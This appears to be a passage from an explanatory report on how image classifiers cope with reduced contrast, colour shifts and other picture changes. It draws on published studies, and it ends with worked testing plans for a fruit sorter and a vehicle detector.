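The strongest of these recipes gives about 15% of the training pictures a contrast level of 0.5 or less, and never goes below 0.2. The DINO recipe never goes below 0.8, and all thirteen CNNs in the 2019 contrast test kept their accuracy at 0.75, so the DINO recipe is unlikely to explain a good score at a level of 0.1. A paper that mentions "colour augmentation" without giving the ranges is therefore of little help to a tester.

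AugMix, a method for making networks more robust, leaves out direct adjustments of colour strength, contrast and brightness, so it gives a network little direct training for the contrast test in ImageNet-C. Some of its other edits still alter colour or contrast, for example by reducing the number of colour levels. De and Pedersen explain that changing the colours can make a picture look like it belongs to another class while its label stays the same.

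### Which of the tested networks had colour training

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner downloaded the weights for their thirteen networks from Keras, a software library. They warn that the networks' developers used different optimisers, training lengths and kinds of augmentation, but don't list which were used for each network. The large gap between InceptionV3 and ResNet50 at low contrast could therefore come from augmentation, and we can't tell whether it does from the results for the released networks.

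Mertens and colleagues point out that AlexNet's colour augmentation is missing from later versions of the network, including the PyTorch version they tested. The AlexNet that lost 40.2% of its accuracy in greyscale was therefore trained without the colour augmentation described in the original paper. That augmentation might not have helped much, since it shifts colours without removing them.

Mertens and colleagues probably used a ResNet50 with much newer training than their other networks. PyTorch offers an older set of ResNet50 weights with a clean accuracy of 76.1% and a newer set with 80.9%. They report 80.3%, which is much closer to the newer set. Their figures for AlexNet and ResNet18 are within 0.1 percentage points of those that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, so these two networks probably had the older training.

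PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using TorchVision latest primitives* credits a new training recipe with the gain of more than 4.7 points. Lightrun's *Improve the accuracy of Classification models by using SOTA recipes and primitives*, a copy of the PyTorch developers' proposal, lists settings for such a recipe. It runs for 600 epochs (passes through the training set), mixes pictures together, erases random patches and uses TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen edit to each picture. TrivialAugment's usual edits include changes to contrast and colour strength.

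*ResNet strikes back* (2021) proposes three training procedures for an unchanged ResNet-50, lasting 100, 300 and 600 epochs. Two studies that both tested "ResNet-50" may therefore have tested networks with very different exposure to faded pictures during training.

Mertens and colleagues concluded that colour sensitivity "appears to be an inherent property of the architecture" and not a result of the training data. Part of their evidence came from Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted in other styles. The table shows the average prediction agreement under hue and saturation changes for networks trained on each version.

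| Network | Hue, ImageNet | Hue, Stylized | Saturation, ImageNet | Saturation, Stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.1% | 44.1% | 74.6% | 78.6% |
| VGG16 | 65.9% | 58.1% | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| ResNet50 | 80.0% | 63.2% | 95.0% | 88.5% |

AlexNet's figures fit the claim fairly well, but the two ResNet50s differ by 17 points under hue shifts, about twice the difference for VGG16. One likely reason is that only the ImageNet ResNet50 was trained with the newer training recipe. The architecture may still matter, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the recipe.

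A cleaner way to check for such effects is to train a second version without the edits that appear in the test. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) did this for a classifier that detects faulty objects in photographs. The version trained with all the edits scored better on unaltered pictures, but some of those edits covered the same ranges as the test. The paper therefore based its conclusions about robustness on the second version.

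### Retraining on random contrast

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner fine-tuned five of their thirteen networks, meaning they briefly continued the training. They blended each training picture with mid-grey to give it a random contrast level between 0.01 and 1. The altered pictures replaced the originals, so the networks did not get more pictures per epoch. The researchers also randomly flipped, zoomed and shifted the pictures. The fine-tuning lasted five epochs, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was very low at 0.000001.

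| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after | Level 0.05, before → after | Level 0.01, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 77% → 77% | 49% → 75% | 60% |
| ResNet50 | 74% → 74% | 7% → 71% | 52% |
| VGG16 | 70% → 71% | 15% → 65% | 50% |
| NASNetMobile | 73% → 73% | 27% → 70% | 45% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71% → 71% | 5% → 66% | 40% |

After fine-tuning, ResNet50 kept 96% of its clean accuracy at a contrast level of 0.05. Its gap to InceptionV3 at this level shrank from 42 points to 4. A network's score at low contrast before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how well the design can learn to handle it.

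The first epoch brought most of the improvement. The other four mainly helped at levels of 0.05 and 0.01. Someone with a trained classifier and suitable labelled pictures could therefore get much of the benefit from one pass through the data.

The results at 0.01 may not apply to ordinary image files, in which rounding leaves only four levels per channel. The paper doesn't mention rounding, and without it the task would have been easier.

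The old and new weights had a correlation above 99.9%. On average, a weight changed by 0.0004 to 0.0025, depending on the network. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner describe this as about 1% of the weights' typical range, but they put that range at around 0.01, which would make the change 4% to 25%. Either way, two ResNet50s with the same clean accuracy and very similar weights differed in accuracy by 64 points at a contrast level of 0.05.

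### Exposure, optimiser and architecture

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner trained networks from scratch, which helps to separate the possible causes. They chose InceptionV3, ResNet50 and DenseNet201 because the released versions had similar sizes and clean accuracies but very different results at low contrast. They trained each new network for ten epochs, with the same preprocessing and image order, and left out flips, crops and other standard augmentation because the randomness would have made the comparison less exact.

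Training on images of varied contrast had by far the largest effect. All the networks trained on such images kept their full clean accuracy down to a contrast level of 0.05, and about half of it at 0.01. This also makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned networks improved merely because they trained for longer.

Among the networks trained without varied contrast, the choice of optimiser had the next largest effect. In all three designs, networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, did better at low contrast than those trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights. But the team used a learning rate of 0.001 for Adam and 0.1 for SGD, so the difference may come partly from the learning rates.

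The architecture made little difference. These networks were trained for only ten epochs and were less accurate than the released ones. The team published accuracy curves relative to clean accuracy, which show how well each network kept its accuracy but not which network was most accurate.

### Retraining on random hue and saturation

In 2023, Mertens and colleagues tried the same approach with colour on AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. They started from the released PyTorch weights and changed the colour of each training picture just before normalisation. They drew the hue shift from a normal distribution with a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 30°. They drew the colour gain from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 95% of the gains were between 0 and 2.

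They used the Adam optimiser with an initial learning rate of 0.00001 and stopped training when the network had gone six epochs without improving on the validation set. The table compares each network before and after retraining with both hue and saturation changes. The last two columns are averages over the full range of each change.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Agreement, hue shifted | Agreement, saturation changed |
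|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% → 56.5% | 43.1% → 62.3% | 74.6% → 85.7% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% → 71.4% | 65.9% → 79.3% | 88.3% → 94.2% |
| ResNet18 | 69.7% → 70.2% | 65.9% → 77.9% | 87.4% → 93.1% |

Average accuracy under saturation changes also rose, from 50.5% to 54.8% for AlexNet and by 2 to 3 points for the other two networks. Mertens and colleagues give no separate greyscale results for the retrained networks. But AlexNet's accuracy varied so little across the 40 colour gains that its greyscale accuracy must have been at least about 39%, compared with 34% before retraining.

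The team used the same validation images to choose the best epoch and to report the results. This may make the clean accuracies slightly higher than they would be on new images, but it can hardly explain agreement gains of 6 to 19 points.

These gains are also evidence that architecture alone doesn't explain how well a network tolerates these changes, because retraining left the architectures the same. Under saturation changes, retrained AlexNet came close to ResNet18 without retraining (85.7% against 87.4%). Retrained VGG16 and ResNet18 were still well ahead of retrained AlexNet, so architecture may limit how much a network can gain, or AlexNet may need longer retraining.

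**Retraining only the last layers.** Mertens and colleagues also retrained only AlexNet's final three layers, keeping its convolutional filters fixed. Agreement under saturation changes rose from 74.6% to 82.0%, two thirds of the gain from retraining the whole network. Under hue shifts, the share was three quarters. Most of the gain therefore came without changing the filters, although the team concluded that the filters are the crucial part because retraining them as well gave better results. AlexNet must already have had many features that did not depend on colour, and its last layers could learn to give them more weight.

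### What carries over to other changes

A network that has practised one change may still fail on another. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner tested their fine-tuned networks on several changes that had not been part of the contrast training:

- **Blur and noise.** The fine-tuned networks did no better or worse than the originals.
- **Gamma correction.** This raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power γ. With γ below 1, the fine-tuned networks did better, in some cases by about 20%. With γ above 1, there was no clear benefit, and some did slightly worse.
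- **Colour casts.** The team dimmed two of the three colour channels. Fine-tuned InceptionV3 and ResNet50 did better than the originals, but the other three networks showed no significant difference.

The result for γ below 1 makes sense because it also washes out the lighter parts of a picture. At γ = 0.3, pixel values of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.62 and 0.94, so the difference between them falls from 0.6 to 0.32. Blur and noise change the signals inside the network in other ways, as described in the previous section.

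In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested more broadly whether training on one distortion helps a network with others. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort pictures into 16 broad categories, using a different kind of distortion for each network. Every network did better than people on the distortion it had trained on. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and did harm in others.

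Training on one kind of noise did not help with another, even when the two looked alike to people. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two did well on all eight distortions used in their training, but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing one, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it.

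Training on one kind of colour change can also fail to improve tolerance of another. When Mertens and colleagues retrained with hue shifts alone, agreement under saturation changes moved by 0.3 points or less in all three networks. Adding saturation changes to the training raised agreement under saturation changes by 6 to 11 points and under hue shifts by 1 to 4 points.

Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit with coloured patterns. They fine-tuned ResNet50s on ImageNet pictures, half of which had a semi-transparent pattern of geometric shapes laid over them. The networks then classified pictures well when the patterns had other shapes, sizes and angles, but did worse when the patterns had new colours. Training with two colour schemes reduced the problem but did not remove it.

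Training on low contrast alone is unlikely to prepare a classifier for photographs taken in dim light. The training pictures should combine low contrast with noise like the camera's. The test should include real dim photographs, because the network may learn to handle only the artificial edits.

### More data or a better recipe?

Large training sets contain many hazy, faded and black-and-white photographs, so a network might learn to tolerate these changes without augmentation. In 2025, Zimmerli and colleagues looked for this effect in 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They changed the saturation or contrast of each ImageNet validation picture by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9, and counted how many correct predictions became wrong. They made the changes with Kornia, whose contrast functions use different blend targets.

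| Model | Training pictures | Lost, saturation | Lost, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| BEiTv2-B, ImageNet | 1.2 million | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| BEiTv2-B, larger ImageNet | 14 million | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| DINOv2-S | 142 million | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 400 million | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP | 400 million | 4.1% | 6.1% |
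| CLIP ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP | 2.5 billion | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DFN | 2 billion | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| SigLIP-B | 22 billion | 3.8% | 6.5% |

ResNet50 lost fewer correct predictions than SigLIP-B, which was trained on about 18,000 times as many pictures. ResNet50's clean accuracy was 80.0%, so it was probably also trained with one of the newer recipes. The CLIP and SigLIP models had a further disadvantage because they had to match pictures to class names without training on ImageNet's labels, and less certain predictions change more easily.

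Comparing models of the same design is fairer. For the CLIP ViT-L/14 models, six times as much MetaCLIP data reduced the loss under contrast changes by 0.8 points. The quality-filtered DFN set reduced it by 3 points with only five times as much data. A larger model also helped. DINOv2-G has 50 times as many weights as DINOv2-S and, trained on the same images, lost less than half as many predictions.

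For BEiTv2, adding the larger ImageNet collection made almost no difference under either change. Zimmerli and colleagues concluded that the usual ImageNet training set is enough for simple colour changes. Their test can't show whether this also holds for very weak contrast or full greyscale, because the factors were spread evenly. Half of the pictures got more contrast or stronger colour, and only about one in nine had a factor below 0.3.

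### When colour training does harm

A classifier that ignored colour completely would lose information it needs for some classes. De and Pedersen cite experiments by Buhrmester and colleagues in which recognising deer, foxes, rabbits, beavers and desert landscapes depended heavily on colour. Greyscale also harmed GoogLeNet's recognition of fruit far more than its recognition of furniture. Mertens and colleagues themselves say complete colour invariance is not desirable.

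Hue shifts carry an extra risk because they can mislead the network. A shift of 30° can make an orange as yellow as a lemon, though the picture is still labelled "orange". With the distribution that Mertens and colleagues used, about one picture in six gets a shift at least that large in that direction. Desaturation and lower contrast don't carry this risk, because they weaken colours without changing one hue into another.

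Average accuracy can stay almost the same even when accuracy on some classes falls sharply. VGG16's clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points after retraining with hue and saturation changes, but a loss of 10 points in 20 of the 1,000 classes would have the same effect. Anyone retraining a classifier this way should therefore compare its clean accuracy on each class before and after, especially for classes that differ mainly in colour. With only 50 validation images per class, chance differences can obscure a real loss, so it helps to group similar classes, such as all the fruits.

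## Deciding how far to trust benchmark accuracy after such a test

Suppose a classifier has a high clean accuracy and keeps nearly all of it when a tester lowers the contrast or removes the colour. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier will be reliable in use. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. A high clean score goes with tolerance of altered pictures, so one model's pass also counts for others with the same score.
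2. A classifier that tolerates these two changes also tolerates others.
3. Edited pictures affect a classifier in the same way as real photographs taken in poor conditions.
4. A good average leaves no serious failures.

The evidence does not fully support any of them.

### Equal clean scores, unequal tolerance

InceptionV3 and ResNet50 were 3 points apart in accuracy on unaltered images but 42 points apart at a contrast level of 0.05. Brief fine-tuning nearly closed the larger gap with tiny changes to the weights. Different training recipes could explain such a gap, but networks can also differ when their recipes are identical.

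*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. It also compares 30 copies of BiT, a larger CNN first trained on 300 million pictures. The copies all started with the weights from that first training and differed only in the random choices made in their final training on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracies, with standard deviations in brackets. The altered pictures are those at the highest strength in ImageNet-C.

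| Pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

If BiT's scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of the copies had clean accuracies within 0.4 points of each other, but their low-contrast scores ranged from about 42% to 50%. Clean accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better on altered pictures, and a good score on one kind of damage did not predict a good score on another. But with groups of only 50 and 30 networks, the comparison could have missed a modest link.

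The paper's name for the cause is underspecification. Many different networks fit the training pictures equally well, so chance decides which one the training produces. One of the paper's examples is an epidemic model in which infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.4 with *D* = 5, but also β = 0.3 with *D* = 10. Early case counts look the same for both, yet the second epidemic peaks at about twice as many infected people. Likewise, two networks can perform equally well on pictures with normal contrast but differ at low contrast.

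Changing the random seed shifted the contrast score by a few points, far less than the gap between InceptionV3 and ResNet50, so the recipe probably matters more than chance. Still, a contrast score applies to one set of weights, so a company that retrains its classifier has to repeat the test, even if the code and the clean accuracy stay the same.

Newer designs with similar clean scores also differ on altered pictures. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) gives these results for noise, blur and snow:

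| Model | Clean | Shot noise | Motion blur | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 67.6% | 34.5% | 27.7% | 25.9% |
| CLIP | 68.3% | 44.1% | 38.6% | 38.2% |
| ResNet50 | 80.1% | 56.3% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
| SynCLR | 80.5% | 43.2% | 37.5% | 40.4% |

SynCLR was trained on computer-generated pictures. The paper suggests that such pictures lack the noise and blur of real photographs, so the model's training included neither.

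### Failures that contrast and colour tests miss

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed the position of objects instead of their colours. They used detailed 3D models of 30 kinds of object found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, and drew them against a plain background in ImageNet's average colour. They tested a released copy of InceptionV3, the design that did best at low contrast among the five CNNs with published figures.

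The network recognised 83% of the drawings in ordinary upright views, so the drawings themselves did not cause the errors that followed. The team then turned each object at random and moved it to random places in the scene. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of these views correctly.

Better lighting did not solve the problem. The team used bright, medium and dark settings, and for the median object the largest difference in accuracy between them was 2.29 points. Turning an object by as little as 8° could change a correct label to a wrong one. The network's confidence tended to be lower when its label was wrong, so rejecting low-confidence answers would catch some of these errors.

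The figure of 3% overstates the danger in everyday use because the random positions include buses lying on their roofs and objects so far away that they cover few pixels. But vehicles do overturn, and the team found real photographs of unusual poses that the network also got wrong. ResNet-50 failed on 99.4% of the poses that InceptionV3 had misclassified, and YOLOv3, which finds and labels objects within a scene, failed on 75.5%.

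Later models did better with unusual views. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and arrangements. In the 2020 comparison of random seeds, the ResNet-50s averaged 25.9% accuracy on it and the BiT copies averaged 52.0%. BiT's score is still far below its clean accuracy of 86.2%, although ObjectNet was scored on only 113 of ImageNet's classes.

A photographic negative replaces each pixel value *v*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − *v*, which is the same as blending with mid-grey at a contrast level of −1. Every difference between pixels keeps its size but changes sign. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues trained small CNNs on normal pictures and tested them on negatives (*On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, 2017). They also tested ten people on the traffic signs.

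| Test | Normal | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| CNN, handwritten digits | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| CNN, traffic signs in colour | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| CNN, traffic signs in grey | 98.1% | 12.3% |
| People, traffic signs in colour | 98.5% | 97.3% |

The network for grey signs had never received a colour picture, so it couldn't depend on colour and would have passed any saturation test. It still misread nearly nine out of ten negative images. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that networks cope better when the training pictures of a class vary more. Birds come in many colours, for example, while a given traffic sign always looks much the same.

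Augmentation sometimes made the problem worse. When the team added shifted and mirrored copies of the digits to the training set, clean accuracy stayed at 99%, but accuracy on negatives fell from 34.7% to 12.4%.

A change to the first layer can largely prevent the failure. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, made the weights of each first-layer filter add up to zero and ignored the sign of its response, so that an edge from light to dark counts the same as one from dark to light. On CIFAR-10, this cut the relative loss on negatives from 60.5% to 1.6%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 82.8% to 77.5%. Training an ordinary network on random colour shifts cut the loss on colour shifts from 25.8% to 2.3%, but reduced the loss on negatives only to 37.7%.

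As described earlier, newer vision-language models also lost more accuracy on negatives than on greyscale pictures.

**Training for the test.** In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50s on edited pictures, using one kind of edit for each network.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Average over all corruptions |
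|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 42.1% |
| Contrast changed | 72.0% | 40.9% |
| Saturation changed | 74.9% | 42.4% |
| Greyscale | 63.3% | 28.3% |

The average covers noise, blur, weather effects and compression as well as contrast and colour. Training on contrast did not raise the average and lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, whereas the brief fine-tuning described earlier barely lowered clean accuracy. The greyscale network did badly on ordinary colour pictures, probably because it had never trained on any.

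### Do edited pictures predict results on real ones?

Taori and colleagues also compared 204 ImageNet models on edited pictures and on seven tests of unedited ones. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure with new photographs. ObjectNet and two sets of video frames add other settings. Two more tests use the same videos but count an answer as correct only if the model also labels the similar neighbouring frames correctly. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

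Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs very well. Among models with ordinary training, it explained almost all of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 95% on ObjectNet. All of these models scored lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. A buyer who expects clear, ordinary photographs therefore has good reason to prefer the model with the higher clean score.

The team had to remove the effect of clean accuracy to find out whether tolerance of edits also helps predict accuracy on new pictures. They defined a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on the new pictures minus the accuracy expected from its clean score. For example, if models with 80% clean accuracy usually score 68% on a new test and one of them scores 71%, its effective robustness is 3 points. They calculated the same measure for edited pictures and correlated the two across models with special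 training or extra data. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

| Unedited test | Contrast | Saturation | Greyscale | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Video frames, YTBB | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
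| Worst nearby frame, ImageNet-Vid | −0.61 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Worst nearby frame, YTBB | −0.54 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

A correlation of 0.26 means that tolerance of low contrast accounts for only about 7% of the differences between models on ImageNetV2. Tolerance of saturation changes accounts for about 30%, but that test consists mostly of pictures with stronger colours. Greyscale is the better test of colour loss, and its results predicted less of the difference between models than the saturation results did.

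The saturation result also depends on the file format. The contrast and saturation figures in the table come from the published ImageNet-C files, which are lightly compressed. When the team made the edits in memory, the correlation between saturation and ObjectNet fell from 0.43 to 0.08.

The negative values for contrast probably come from networks trained on adversarial attacks. These networks did well on neighbouring video frames but badly on low contrast. The positive values don't show that training on an edit will help with real pictures. The network trained on saturation changes had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2, about the same as the ordinary network's.

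The weak correlations are good evidence that a contrast test doesn't measure general reliability. They are much weaker evidence about fog, where low contrast is part of the problem, because none of the seven tests was designed to collect hazy or dim photographs.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reported that some sets of edits predict results on real pictures much better than others. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues were more positive in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025). They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, comparing scores on edited clear-weather pictures with scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

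| Edited pictures | Real pictures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 edits | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The high figure for the average is consistent with the 2020 study. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated plain scores, so a model that is better overall scores higher on both tests, whereas Taori and colleagues removed that effect. Real bad weather may also resemble the edits more than a new set of ordinary photographs does. A tester can reasonably use an average over many edits to shortlist models for bad weather. But an edit named after one kind of weather may be a poor guide to results in that weather, since artificial frost predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did.

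### Photographs with naturally low contrast

Some photographs have low contrast even before any editing. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Human Visual Contrast Sensitivity and Machine Vision Robustness*, labelled the main colour of the object in each CIFAR test picture and combined these labels with existing background-colour labels. They then grouped the pictures by how strongly the two colours contrast. For CIFAR-10, the lowest-contrast group has 1,690 pictures and the highest-contrast group has 2,820.

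Accuracy tended to rise with colour contrast in all six networks tested. The effect was stronger with 100 classes than with 10, and weaker in Vision Transformers than in ResNets. Adding noise made the ResNets depend even more on colour contrast, which fits the earlier finding that low contrast and noise do the most harm when combined.

These groups measure something different from a contrast edit, which fades the whole picture. A brown bird on brown earth can still have plenty of contrast within its feathers. The groups may also contain different kinds of object. Aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, for example, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from the subject rather than the contrast.

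House numbers avoid some of this difficulty, because any digit can appear on any wall. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) and Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) both use SVHN, a collection of street photographs of house numbers. They separate pictures with naturally low contrast from those with high contrast, so that a network can be trained on one group and tested on the other. Low-contrast photographs may also be darker or more blurred, so a drop in accuracy still can't be attributed to contrast alone.

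Anyone with a labelled test set can make a similar check. The tester measures the spread of brightness values in each photograph, sorts the photographs by that spread, and compares accuracy in the lowest tenth with accuracy in the rest. If accuracy is much lower in the lowest tenth but the contrast edit reduced accuracy only slightly, the cause is probably something that comes with low contrast in real pictures, such as noise.

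### Changing the light before the camera's processing

A camera changes brightness and colour before it saves a picture. In *Logarithmic Lenses*, Maxwell, Singhania and colleagues used raw data recorded before most of that processing, when values are still proportional to the light. About 100 people took some 10,000 photographs of ten kinds of object. The team randomly changed the light level or colour balance in the raw data, then converted the pictures to ordinary JPEGs or to logarithms of the raw values.

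| Network and input | Original | Light level | Colour balance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, JPEG | 86.9% | 72.8% | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| ResNet18, logarithms | 90.6% | 87.2% | 86.9% | 83.9% |
| DenseNet121, JPEG | 91.4% | 91.0% | 84.7% | 81.0% |
| DenseNet121, logarithms | 91.9% | 91.8% | 88.0% | 86.9% |

With JPEG input, ResNet18 lost 14 points of accuracy when the light level changed and DenseNet121 lost less than one, although their clean scores were only 4.5 points apart. Using the logarithms of pixel values as input helped ResNet18 most. Halving the light subtracts the same constant (about 0.69) from every logarithm. The differences between pixels stay the same, so a filter whose weights add up to zero responds exactly as before.

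This test imitates real lighting more closely than editing a finished picture does, but it leaves the noise of the original photograph unchanged. The networks were also trained on only about 7,000 pictures, so classifiers with more training data may lose less accuracy.

A different camera can also reveal differences between networks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed used in their final training. Their scores varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training set than on the standard test set. Only 287 pictures came from the new camera, but sampling error would not easily explain the extra variation.

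### Good averages and bad worst cases

Suppose a tester gives each picture one random combination of hue, saturation and brightness, and the network labels 97% correctly. The network might mislabel the same 3% of pictures whatever the combination, in which case trying 100 combinations per picture would find no new failures. Or it might mislabel each picture under 3% of the combinations. Then 100 random tries per picture would find at least one failure for about 95% of the pictures.

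Searching for the worst setting matters less when only contrast changes, because accuracy usually falls steadily as contrast falls. The lowest contrast tested is then almost always the worst, and an ordinary curve of accuracy against contrast already includes it. Combined colour edits have no such order from mild to harmful. Four settings with ten steps each make 10,000 combinations, and a harmful one can lie between two harmless ones.

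Testers can search in two main ways. They can try several random settings and keep the one with the largest error, or repeatedly calculate and apply the small adjustment that would increase the error most. The second method usually needs access to the network's weights.

Colour shifting began as an attack of this kind, in which an adversary looks for a shift that fools the network. Le and Kayal instead used random shifts, which cut their ordinary CNN's accuracy from 82.8% to 61.4%. Trying more shifts per picture, and counting the picture as wrong if any of them fools the network, can only lower that figure.

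*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* reports how well networks recognised street signs that had lost much of their colour. One network, trained on the worst of ten generated versions of each picture, scored 89.4% at the strongest level of colour loss. A network with ordinary training scored 78.8%, even though its training set included labelled signs with mild colour loss. A third, trained against worst-case pixel noise, scored 64.9%, so training on the worst cases of the wrong kind of change may lower accuracy. The comparison did not include a network trained on random versions from the same generator, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the worst version.

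The difference between random changes and changes found by search can be much larger for pixel noise. In Taori and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 41.6% accuracy on the visible corruptions but 21.2% under four attacks with changes that were hard to see. A network trained on contrast changes averaged about 17% under the same attacks, so that training gave no protection.

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that a picture's contrast also affects how well attacks and defences work. One likely reason is that an attack of fixed size is larger relative to the variation in brightness or colour when a picture has low contrast.

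### What a pass or a failure is still good for

Contrast and saturation tests take little work because they need no new photographs or labels, and the tester can repeat them exactly after every update. A pass rules out one common failure, at least for the formula and strengths used. Many CNNs released in the 2010s, for example, lost most of their accuracy at contrast levels where people could still recognise the objects.

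A failure is often more informative than a pass. A network that can't recognise evenly faded pictures will probably also do badly in fog of similar strength, which fades the scene unevenly and may come with noise. A few epochs of training on varied contrast fixed this fault in five CNNs, so it may be easy to repair. Failures in particular classes can show where the network depends on colour.

Some failures don't matter. A contrast level of 0.05 is irrelevant to a camera in a well-lit room, and a classifier that grades ripeness by colour ought to fail in greyscale. Taori and colleagues warn against treating their results as a reason to stop research on artificial changes. They consider these changes a good starting point because each is precisely defined and easy to apply.

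### Worked example: a fruit sorter and a vehicle detector

Suppose two companies each have a model that scores 96% on its own clean test pictures and has passed a contrast test down to a level of 0.3. One wants to sort fruit on a conveyor belt, and the other wants to detect vehicles from a moving car. They need different further tests:

| Test | Fruit sorter | Vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | Mild levels, for a dirty lens or ageing lamps | Down to failure, with camera noise added |
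| Greyscale | To find the classes that need colour | To confirm that colour matters little |
| Colour casts | Essential | Street lamps, sunset and headlights |
| Unusual positions | Long fruit and fruit partly covered by others | Essential, including overturned and very close vehicles |
| Real pictures | Dimmed lamps, new lamps and a second camera | Night, fog, rain, snow and low sun |
| Worst case | A grid of possible lamp settings | Consecutive frames and combined conditions |

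The fruit-sorting company controls the belt, camera and lamps, so very low contrast is unlikely. Colour is the greater risk. In Maxwell and colleagues' tests with JPEG pictures, a changed colour balance reduced ResNet18's accuracy from 85.5% to 46.0% for bananas, from 82.5% to 66.5% for apples and from 95.0% to 89.0% for tomatoes. Each class had 200 test pictures, so the drop for bananas is far too large to be chance. With logarithms as input, accuracy for bananas fell only from 91.5% to 81.0%.

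The company should photograph the same fruit under the old and new lamps and compare the results for each class. Until it has those photographs, it can use Afifi and Brown's method to imitate white-balance errors. Their work also suggests why a network trained on pictures from the web might misclassify photographs with strong colour casts. People tend to discard such photographs, so the training pictures include few of them.

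If the sorter grades ripeness and still scores 96% in greyscale, the company should check its test set. The ripe and unripe fruit may differ in size or background, which would let the model tell them apart without colour.

Mistakes do little harm here and staff can correct them, so the company can reasonably base its decision on average accuracy per class. If the score falls from 96% to 90% as the lamps age, replacing the lamps more often may be cheaper than retraining the model. The company can start using the sorter once the sorter works across the expected range of lamp settings.

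The company can't control the light, the weather or the position of the vehicles its detector must find, and one missed lorry can kill someone. Passing the contrast test at 0.3 is only a minimum requirement. The low correlations for night and fog mean that the company needs real photographs of both. It also needs photographs of overturned, partly hidden and very close vehicles, because the pose failures occurred in every kind of lighting. The right measures are the share of vehicles the detector misses and the number of false alarms, since it has to find objects as well as label them.

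The company should set a limit for each condition, rather than rely only on an average over all of them, and reject the detector if it exceeds any limit. If the limit in fog is one missed vehicle in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 independent foggy examples without a miss to be 95% confident that the detector meets it. Consecutive frames of the same lorry would not count as independent examples.
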